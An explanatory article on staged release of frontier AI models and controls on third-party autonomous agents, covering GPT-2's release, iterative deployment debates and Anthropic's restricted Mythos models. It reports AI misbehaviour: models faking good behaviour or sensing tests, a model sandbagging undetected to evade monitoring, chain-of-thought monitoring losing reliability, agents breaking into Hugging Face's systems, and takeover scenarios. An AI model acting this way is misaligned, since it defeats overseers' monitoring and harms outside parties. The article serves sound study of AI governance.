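# Staged release of frontier AI models and controls on third-party autonomous agents

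## How models are released and how agents are built on them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The few companies that train such models and serve them to others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called providers. A provider has to decide who may use a new model, by what route and how soon. Under staged release, it widens access in steps and looks for problems between them. Outsiders with access can build software around the model that lets it pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Such a system is called an autonomous agent, or a third-party agent if someone other than the provider builds or runs it. The route of release largely determines how much the provider can later learn about the agents built on its model, and whether it can stop them.

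### What the provider keeps at each form of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders can study and audit more open systems better, but developers find it harder to control the risks.

At the closed end, only the company's own staff use the model. The company can log every use, retrain the model or delete it. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher began this way. The public knew about them but could not use them. Nobody outside the company can check its claims about such a model, and the samples it chooses to publish may make the model look better than it is. Staff may also be using a model well ahead of any available to the public.

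With vetted access, the provider admits customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Solaiman treats this "gating" as a separate choice that a provider can combine with several of the technical routes below. Vetting works best when the model stays on the provider's servers, because the provider can then revoke a customer's access. It works poorly for downloaded files, because researchers share them with colleagues. Even with a hosted model, the provider cannot fully detect whether people share passwords or screens.

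An app such as ChatGPT lets anyone with an account use the model through an interface that the provider designed. The provider can read the conversations, change the underlying model and close accounts. Users can do little beyond what the interface offers.

An API is an interface through which outside software sends requests to the model on the provider's servers. The provider can still track accounts, cap the rate of requests, and replace or retire the model, but it does not control the design of the product built on the model. It receives the text of each request, but it need not know which program sent it or who is using that program. The provider may also keep no record of the requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineering post from OpenAI, mentions customers who opt into "zero data retention", whose data OpenAI does not keep. A provider might screen such requests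 as they arrive, but it cannot review them later.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves) stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can inspect the training examples and delete the fine-tuned copy. But that copy may behave differently from the model the provider tested before release.

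Publishing the weights for download ends nearly all of this control. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and Solaiman points out that users can remove safety controls such as content filters. The largest models need more computing power than a home machine has, which prevents some people from running them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists a developer's inability to decommission an open-weight model as a source of risk in its own right. The developer can publish a better version, but the old one stays in circulation.

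A provider can reverse any form of release short of downloadable weights by switching off a server, but it cannot recall weights once they are published. Switching off the server prevents further use of the model but doesn't affect what people have already made with it. These forms of release also stay reversible only if the provider keeps the weights secure. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

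### How "staged release" changed its meaning

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and called the process staged release. Each stage made a set of weights public. If the smaller versions had turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could have withheld the larger ones, but it could not have recalled those already released.

The companies with the most capable models now mostly keep the weights private, and "staged release" has come to also cover giving a growing group of people access to a hosted model. Gipiškis and colleagues list the two practices separately. In their "staged release of model weights", a developer first offers the model through an API, studies what it can do, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that the risk to society is minimal. In their "gradual or incremental" release of access, the provider offers the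 hosted model to a small, selected group of customers before others. With hosted access, the provider can learn from how people use the model and can update or withdraw every copy if something goes wrong.

In this newer sense, "staged release" is a loose term. Each step can add people (staff, outside testers, vetted customers, everyone) or features, as when a provider launches a model without fine-tuning and adds it later. The term also does not specify how narrow the first step must be or how long it should last. Solaiman found no standard time frame, though she thought substantial research into a system's social effects takes weeks or months and sometimes years. A company could give paying subscribers access a few days before everyone else and call that a staged release. It therefore matters which practice someone means when they claim that staged release works. GPT-2, for example, is evidence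 about publishing model weights in order of size, and that evidence applies only partly to a hosted model that its provider can monitor and switch off.

A provider cannot easily apply staged release to the software that customers write around its model. It can limit requests and forbid certain uses in its terms, but software that turns a model into an agent is hard to define, let alone block.

### The agent loop

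A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, someone has to write a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop of repeated calls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating, and does not count a system without this loop as an agent.

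The loop begins when the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, sets a goal. The scaffold combines the goal with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out any request, for instance by opening a web page or running a command on the operator's computer, then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

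Auto-GPT was the first widely known program of this kind. Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave the code away. He posted a demonstration on 30 March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4 (DirectIndustry, 2023). By April it ranked first on GitHub, the site where programmers share code (Zvi Mowshowitz, *On AutoGPT*, 2023). Richards and his volunteers supplied the program, and users bought the model calls from OpenAI. According to the project's guide, *Auto-GPT: An Autonomous GPT-4 Experiment* (2023), each user needed a paid OpenAI account and pasted its key into a settings file.

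*LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (Weng, 2023) reproduces the standing instructions. They gave the model a name, a role and a list of goals, and told it to make its decisions "independently without seeking user assistance". They also said that its short-term memory held about 4,000 words, so it should save anything important to a file. They listed twenty commands, including searching the web, reading a website, writing a file, running code and starting more agents. The model had to answer in a fixed format, with one part for its reasoning, a plan and self-criticism, and another for a single command.

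Suppose an operator asks Auto-GPT to find the opening hours of three public libraries and save them in a file. The program sends its instructions and the goal to GPT-4, which returns a short plan and a search command with a search phrase. The program shows the operator this command and runs it only after the operator types "y". It then stores the results and includes them in the next call. The second reply contains a command to read the first library's website, along with the question to answer from the page. Two more calls deal with the other libraries. The fifth reply contains a command to write the hours to a file, and the sixth contains the command "task_complete", which shuts the program down. OpenAI's servers have handled at least six requests for text, but the searching, reading and writing all took place elsewhere.

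Weng described Auto-GPT as a proof of concept with many reliability problems. Much of its code only dealt with the format of the model's replies, and language models of the time handled unexpected errors in a plan poorly. Mowshowitz reported that Auto-GPT strayed from its task, repeated the same steps and left work unfinished, and that it had achieved almost nothing apart from some market research. Even so, people were already arguing about whether anyone should build such agents.

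The loop has hardly changed since. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add a diagram to a project's description file. The model's first reply contains a request to print the file. The program on the user's computer prints it, appends the contents to the conversation and calls the model again. This cycle continues until the model produces a message that the diagram is in place. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the whole conversation so far each time it calls the model, or a compressed version once it grows too long, so whoever hosts the model receives a fairly full record of the work as it happens. A user can point Codex at any server that implements the same interface, so the host may not be OpenAI.

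The model inside the loop has changed. Auto-GPT relied on written instructions to make GPT-4 act as an agent. Reid and colleagues explain that companies now train their models to act as agents, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Reid and colleagues credit this training with much of the rapid improvement in agents since late 2024. Progress has been fastest in software, where errors show up quickly, and slower in fields like law, where only a qualified person can tell whether the work is right. Third-party agents therefore now draw on skills that the provider deliberately trained into the model, even if the provider has never seen the scaffold.

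### Who stands behind an agent, and whom it acts on

Four parties have a stake in what an agent does. The provider trains and serves the model, the agent builder writes the scaffold, and the operator runs the agent and sets its goal. The fourth party is the people and websites the agent acts on, who may have no relationship with any of the other three. In the library example, these are OpenAI, Richards and his volunteers, the person who typed in the goal, and the libraries.

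One company can fill several of these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers thirty prominent agents, based on public documents and corrections from the companies that responded. OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. For Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot provides the templates, and a business customer configures and starts the agent. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use the agents, and customers cannot inspect the model. Nearly all of the thirty agents ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so most of the market depends on a few providers. But nine let the user choose between models from different providers, so a provider that refuses to serve an agent may only send it to a competitor.

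Agent builders often leave responsibility with the operator. Anyone who used Auto-GPT, for example, agreed to bear all the risks and to indemnify its developers. A company usually needs approval from its own risk and compliance staff before it deploys an agent. Reid and colleagues observe that private users of open-ended agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program, have no such reviewers and approve their own use.

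People and websites often cannot tell that they are dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI, and six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity holds that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant, and may therefore disregard the file a website uses to tell automated visitors what to leave alone.

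### Levels of autonomy

Agents also differ in how much they leave to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and divides it into five levels according to the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model, tools and computer constant.

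| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for views on direction | Comments, pauses the work and requests changes |
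| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a login or a sign-off | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the log and presses an emergency stop |

Their "operator" at level 1 is a user who steers the agent. In debates about agents, the word usually means nearly the opposite, since an operator may set a goal and walk away. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, meaning the capacity to act. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask the user has low autonomy and high agency.

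The central claim of "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" is that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from the model's capability. Auto-GPT supports this. By default, it asked the user to authorise each command. In "continuous mode" it ran without authorisation, and the user could only watch or press Ctrl+C to stop it, which is very nearly level 5, the paper's highest level of autonomy. The developers advised against this mode and called it potentially dangerous, but users could turn it on by adding one word to the command line. Both modes used the same model, GPT-4, so a provider cannot tell from testing a model how autonomously people will run it.

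Staufer and colleagues applied the five levels to their thirty agents. Chat assistants mostly fell between levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at level 4 or 5. Agents for business workflows are at level 1 or 2 while a person sets them up step by step, but many then run at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change, with nobody involved while they work.

Among people who accept all of this, some think that releasing models early and in small steps helps society adapt to them, while others think providers should hold new models back or admit only vetted users at first. They also disagree about whether providers or governments should restrict the autonomous agents that third parties build and run on those models.

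## The case for releasing early and in small steps

OpenAI releases models early and gradually, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It learns from how people use each model and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI gave its reasons in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The case has four premises, and they do not all support the same kind of release.

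### The premises

The first premise is that real use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI argues that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan without releasing anything. Once a model is public, its maker learns how people use it, including in ways its testers never thought of. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) adds that theory alone will not predict every problem, so the company tests each model before release and keeps measuring afterwards. A provider can learn from release only if it can see how people use the model, which depends on the form of release.

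A second premise is that people and institutions adapt to what they can try. OpenAI wants the public and policymakers to experience the benefits and downsides of AI for themselves, so that they can adjust the economy and pass regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. A teacher, for example, learns more about which homework a chatbot undermines by watching pupils use it than she could have from any advance description. Whether institutions use the time to adapt is an empirical question.

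Small steps are also supposed to prevent one large jump, which happens if a company keeps several generations of models to itself and then releases the latest, so that the public meets all the accumulated change at once. Unused or unseen capability is called an overhang. OpenAI wants to avoid situations in which society has only one chance to get things right. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, a mistake with it should do only slightly more harm than the previous mistake did.

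That reasoning depends on capability growing fairly steadily. OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but it now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The current model is the best available guide to the next one if progress is continuous. If progress comes in a leap, experience with today's models is poor preparation, and the most a company can do is practise being careful. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged the release of ChatGPT by which of these views they already held.

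The fourth premise is that wide access spreads power. In 2023 OpenAI expected wide access to produce more research and bring in ideas from more people. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, say they believe the future is safer if power is broadly distributed, because more of the world can then help society withstand disruption from AI. They compare AI to the car, which people kept driving while societies added the seat belts, driving licences and crash tests that made it broadly beneficial.

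A few hundred outside testers could provide much of what the first premise requires. The third requires frequent steps but places little constraint on how many people each step should reach. Only the second and fourth require release to the general public. The fourth gives no reason to go slowly, since releasing everything to everyone at once would also spread power. Evidence that a limited trial found serious faults therefore supports only the first premise.

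OpenAI always presented the case as conditional. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefits and risks could shift if releases empowered malicious actors, disrupted society or sped up an unsafe race, and that it would then change its plans significantly. By 2025 it had listed alternatives, such as limiting a model to trusted users or releasing a technology the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

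### The GPT-2 release

OpenAI had tried a gradual release years before it wrote any of this down. Its *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue in coherent prose for a page or more. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half the results were reasonable.

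OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others online. It published a technical paper and the smallest version (124 million parameters, by its later count), but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what should happen next.

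*OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but criticised how it did so, particularly its hints of danger without supporting evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research cannot progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people might misuse a model.

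In May OpenAI released the second version, with 355 million parameters, and announced a plan to publish the rest in stages. It argued that many others could already train a model of that size. It also gave the two larger versions to selected partners and published a large collection of GPT-2's outputs, so that researchers could study how to detect them. The third version, with 774 million parameters, followed in August and the full model in November.

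Four research institutions studied GPT-2 under this arrangement. Cornell University studied how easily AI-written disinformation deceives people. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning on a specialised subject.

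Cornell's early results on GPT-2's persuasiveness were fairly alarming, and OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might, so the figure measures GPT-2 working with a human editor. By November, Cornell had compared the model's different sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI considered the last increase small and counted it as a reason to release the full model.

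A company that only asks whether the next model is much more dangerous than the last can approve, one at a time, a series of increases in risk that it would have refused as a single release. The final step added 0.19 points to the credibility score, but the last two steps together added 0.84, and OpenAI described the full model as significantly more credible than the 355-million-parameter version.

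The Middlebury researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material and found that they could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence that anyone had done so. That finding is weak because OpenAI could not monitor how people used downloaded copies. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

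Detecting machine-written text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI estimated in August that a usable system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. On a website with a million human-written posts a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 posts, while one that wrongly flagged 0.1% would flag 1,000. OpenAI published its detector anyway, knowing that this would also help people evade it.

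*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release of GPT-2 as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI's partners made good use of the time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, but they did so with private access to the larger versions. Apart from the lack of known misuse, little in OpenAI's published findings came from the public's use of the smaller versions. The GPT-2 release therefore supports the case for a period of research by selected partners at least as well as it supports the case for early release to everyone.

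The time gained by staging the release was also limited. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and researchers at Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, other organisations had released larger language models. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release to study. Others, including the AI company Hugging Face and the researchers behind GROVER, a similar model, had already copied the practice.

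### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

In a 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as a case of too much caution. It associated the 2019 decision with the old view of AGI as a sudden leap, under which a company treats systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research and a co-author of both the February announcement and the May update, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote on X that GPT-2's release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. He added that none of this had anything to do with expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

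The record from 2019 supports Brundage's account of OpenAI's motive. In its February announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing the misuse of language models at scale and did not mention a leap to AGI. It is less clear whether OpenAI intended a staged release from the beginning. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it first announced the plan to release the larger versions step by step in its May update. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that OpenAI had "revised its stance" in May. Brundage's account fits OpenAI's actions over the nine months better than it fits the February announcement.

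The two sides mainly disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. Nolan quotes Brundage's worry that the new account treated concerns as alarmist, and that a company would therefore keep releasing models unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Brundage called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

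GPT-2's apparent harmlessness doesn't settle whether OpenAI's caution was justified. The caution may have been unnecessary, it may have worked, or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing whatever the release schedule. OpenAI also had to decide in February 2019, before any of the partners had reported, so its decision could have been reasonable on the evidence available even if it looks excessive now that the danger has not appeared.

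### The gap between internal and public models

A provider that delays a model's public release usually keeps using the model internally. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the models a company uses and those the public can use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the notes blog of AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its case for early release on this gap. Its main concern is an AI takeover, whether the AI acts on goals that no human shares or on behalf of a few people who control it.

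The argument starts from a cycle in which a company uses a new model for AI research, where it helps build a stronger successor, and then releases the successor to the public. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does. If not, the company uses it to help build the next model, and the cycle repeats. In this scenario, the takeover happens after public release, so a safety test just before release seems like the obvious precaution.

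The author thinks such a test comes too late. The successor's goals depend on the model that did the research, so a company that has let a misaligned model automate that research has already lost control of the successor. The company also couldn't count on keeping the successor from the public. The successor might fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who want to withhold it. Competitors and rival governments would create pressure to release such a useful model. Even if everyone at the company refused to release it, the model might escape or a thief might copy its weights.

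If the final test offers so little protection, delay has to be worth its drawbacks, which the author thinks are serious. The public and most officials would not see how fast AI was advancing. Few would have access to frontier models, and outside safety researchers would have only weaker ones to study and work with. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the decisive advances, which contributes to the lack of an effective response. The author thinks releasing a model only to a small circle of partners would miss most of the benefits, and therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model. If a model can nearly automate AI research, the author would have the company release it to the public before using it for that research, which reverses the usual order.

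When the author was writing, Anthropic was still withholding Claude Mythos Preview, which it had started using internally four months earlier. The US government had already restricted Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

Companies already use models heavily in their own research, though people still direct it. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also said its researchers were running more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. These measurements, all OpenAI's own, support the first step of the argument, that models help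 to build their successors, but they show far less than the full automation its strongest conclusions depend on.

The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, for instance when a model is the first that could help someone build a biological weapon. Over one to five years the author finds the effect unclear, because public release also teaches people about the risks and lets more defenders prepare. The author also concedes that, if misuse were the only concern, it might even be best to keep public models permanently far behind the best ones, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. But this would take great discipline and cost a lot of money, and if public models ever caught up in one jump, society would be less prepared than if they had improved steadily.

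The author thinks it plausible that the biggest drawback of public release is that it speeds up AI research elsewhere. Other companies can use a released model to automate their own work, or train their models on its outputs (distillation). This brings powerful AI closer and shrinks the leading company's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits still outweigh this drawback, but does not discuss the effect on the company's own budget. Sales of a released model help pay for the next training run, so a delay that reduces revenue may also slow the company's internal progress.

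### Objections and replies

OpenAI also gave the danger of speeding up a race as one of its reasons for changing course in 2023. A release gives competitors a research tool, shows them what is possible, and helps them raise money to match it. A company that fears falling behind may then cut short its own safety tests.

Defenders of early release can answer that competitors would reach the same capabilities anyway. The replications of GPT-2 partly support this, since they took place while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. However, the groups that replicated it had a published paper and a working small version to learn from, so the replications don't show how fast those groups would have moved if OpenAI had announced nothing. A provider can also block requests that would help with frontier AI research, and *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic has begun trying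 to do this. Blocking these requests limits the model's use as a research tool but does not change the effect on investors and competitors. The objection is strongest against releasing a model well ahead of any on the market, and it is much weaker once competitors have something similar.

Another objection is that a run of harmless releases is weak evidence about the next model. Nobody can infer much about a system that runs commands on a computer from one that wrote short and sometimes absurd essays. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little in their impact.

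OpenAI replies that it assesses each model afresh, before and after release, and adds safeguards as capability grows. This is sensible, but if the record of past models is a poor guide, the company has to rely on its pre-release tests to judge whether the next step is safe, even though the case for early release starts from the premise that such tests miss things.

Critics also object that the lessons may come only after someone has been hurt. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before OpenAI has dealt with them. He called the company's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, thought it was an excuse for releasing systems without first testing them properly in a closed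 environment.

The best reply is that weak models' failures do little harm, so it is better to learn from those than from the failures of strong models. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can also correct it within days or switch it off. This works well for insulting answers and tolerably well for a new kind of scam, but not for harm that nobody can reverse, such as the spread of an engineered pathogen. The case for learning by release therefore weakens as models become more capable, and OpenAI said in 2023 that it was becoming more cautious for roughly this reason.

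An unreleased model can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test.

### How OpenAI's position shifted in 2026

In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki still put broad access first, but they also wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when necessary. Three months later, Pachocki (2026) wrote much more urgently in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also called for mandatory safety standards that independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

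In the essay, Pachocki says he expects AI systems over the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the past three years, and to increasingly drive their own development. If he is right, a company will find it hard to keep the steps small, no matter how often it releases models.

A provider may also learn less from real use just as its models become more dangerous, because it can only learn from use if it can tell why a model did what it did. OpenAI has mainly checked its models' behaviour by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down.

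Pachocki still sees defence as a strong reason to keep training better models quickly. He believes there is only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical computer systems, and he says that defence will be a primary focus of OpenAI's deployment. This reason for release differs from the four premises, and a company could act on it by giving access only to the people who protect those systems. However, he has not given up on wide access, and a personal AGI for everyone remains one of the company's aims.

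OpenAI had already suggested in 2023 that leading developers might need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. Its chief scientist now thinks they will need to do so soon. His proposal also partly meets the condition set in *Beware delaying public deployment*, because it would slow development as well as release. But his essay sets no limit on how OpenAI's own researchers may use the models they already have, and he reaffirms the goal of building an automated AI researcher.

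## The case for holding back or admitting vetted users first

The case for caution starts with irreversible harms, because iterative deployment depends on the provider being able to correct what goes wrong. If an attacker uses a model to destroy a hospital's records, the provider cannot restore them, even if it can block the next attacker.

No one can recall a capability once it has spread. Even if a developer switches off a hosted model, users keep whatever they have already made with it. For example, an exploit (a working method of attack through a software flaw) stays useful until everyone who runs the software has installed a fix.

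Who gets the capability first also matters. Suppose a model is good at finding software flaws, and attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Attackers can immediately exploit the first flaw they find, while defenders have to confirm the flaw, write and test a patch, and get people to install it. A head start lets defenders begin this work before attackers can obtain the model, which leaves fewer flaws for attackers to exploit.

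A head start helps most when many old flaws remain to be found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. A head start helps less in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. The case for caution there rests mainly on the harm being irreversible.

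### Three versions of caution

People who want more caution than iterative deployment offers may favor holding a model back until it passes certain tests, admitting vetted users first, or not building it at all.

Holding a model back until it passes tests works only as well as the tests do. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by David Janků, warns that some dangerous abilities may appear only in real use, or only after customers fine-tune the model or put it in a scaffold. It adds that a sufficiently advanced model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. There is now some evidence for this last concern. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, were more likely than any other recent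 Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

The theory behind vetted access dates back to at least 2022, when *Structured Access*, by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, proposed that developers let people interact with a model under controls but keep the model itself. For this to work, the developer has to limit what people can do with the model and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or copying it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applied a similar idea to cybersecurity under the name "differential access". It proposed tighter controls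 for riskier capabilities, with priority for defenders even under the tightest controls.

Janků himself wants policymakers to define which systems are too risky to develop, and to require guarantees of safety before development starts. A company that finds in testing that a new model is dangerous can decline to release it, but a thief may still copy it or an employee may release it by accident. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports his view that keeping a model unreleased does not contain it. But not building a model means giving up its use in defence. It also prevents the harm only if competitors refrain too, so Janků calls for international cooperation as well.

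These policies guard against different dangers. Vetting keeps out malicious customers but doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer. Withholding a model from every customer deals with both problems, though the company usually keeps using it internally. Only not building the model removes the risk of theft and of accidents during testing.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

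Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It judged that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to it.

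When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, it chose ones for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came from over fifteen countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

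By then, members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic never presented the restriction as permanent, because it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The programme had 200 members, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for defence.

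### The paired releases of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to Glasswing members as an upgrade. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that the US government and approved biology researchers could also use Mythos 5.

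Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that sort requests by how risky they look. When a classifier blocks a request, an older and weaker Claude model answers it. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also said its testing had found no universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any subject.

A week before this release, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer, itself included, with safeguards robust enough for such a release. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards seem to have gained strength by giving up precision. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable would also turn away some legitimate security work, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).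 Even so, Anthropic went from withholding this class of model to selling it publicly in nine weeks.

Access to the less restricted models widened over the following months, though the US government interrupted this by ordering Anthropic to suspend both. In August Anthropic extended Mythos 5's security features to more defenders through partner companies. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. On 6 October it opened a larger scheme with three levels of access, and Glasswing members moved to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms. An individual applying for the lowest level needs a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

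All three levels include Mythos models. In April, Anthropic itself selected who could use a Mythos model from among the organisations that maintain the world's most important software. By October, a freelance researcher with a passport could apply for access, though with more safeguards in place than for a Glasswing member.

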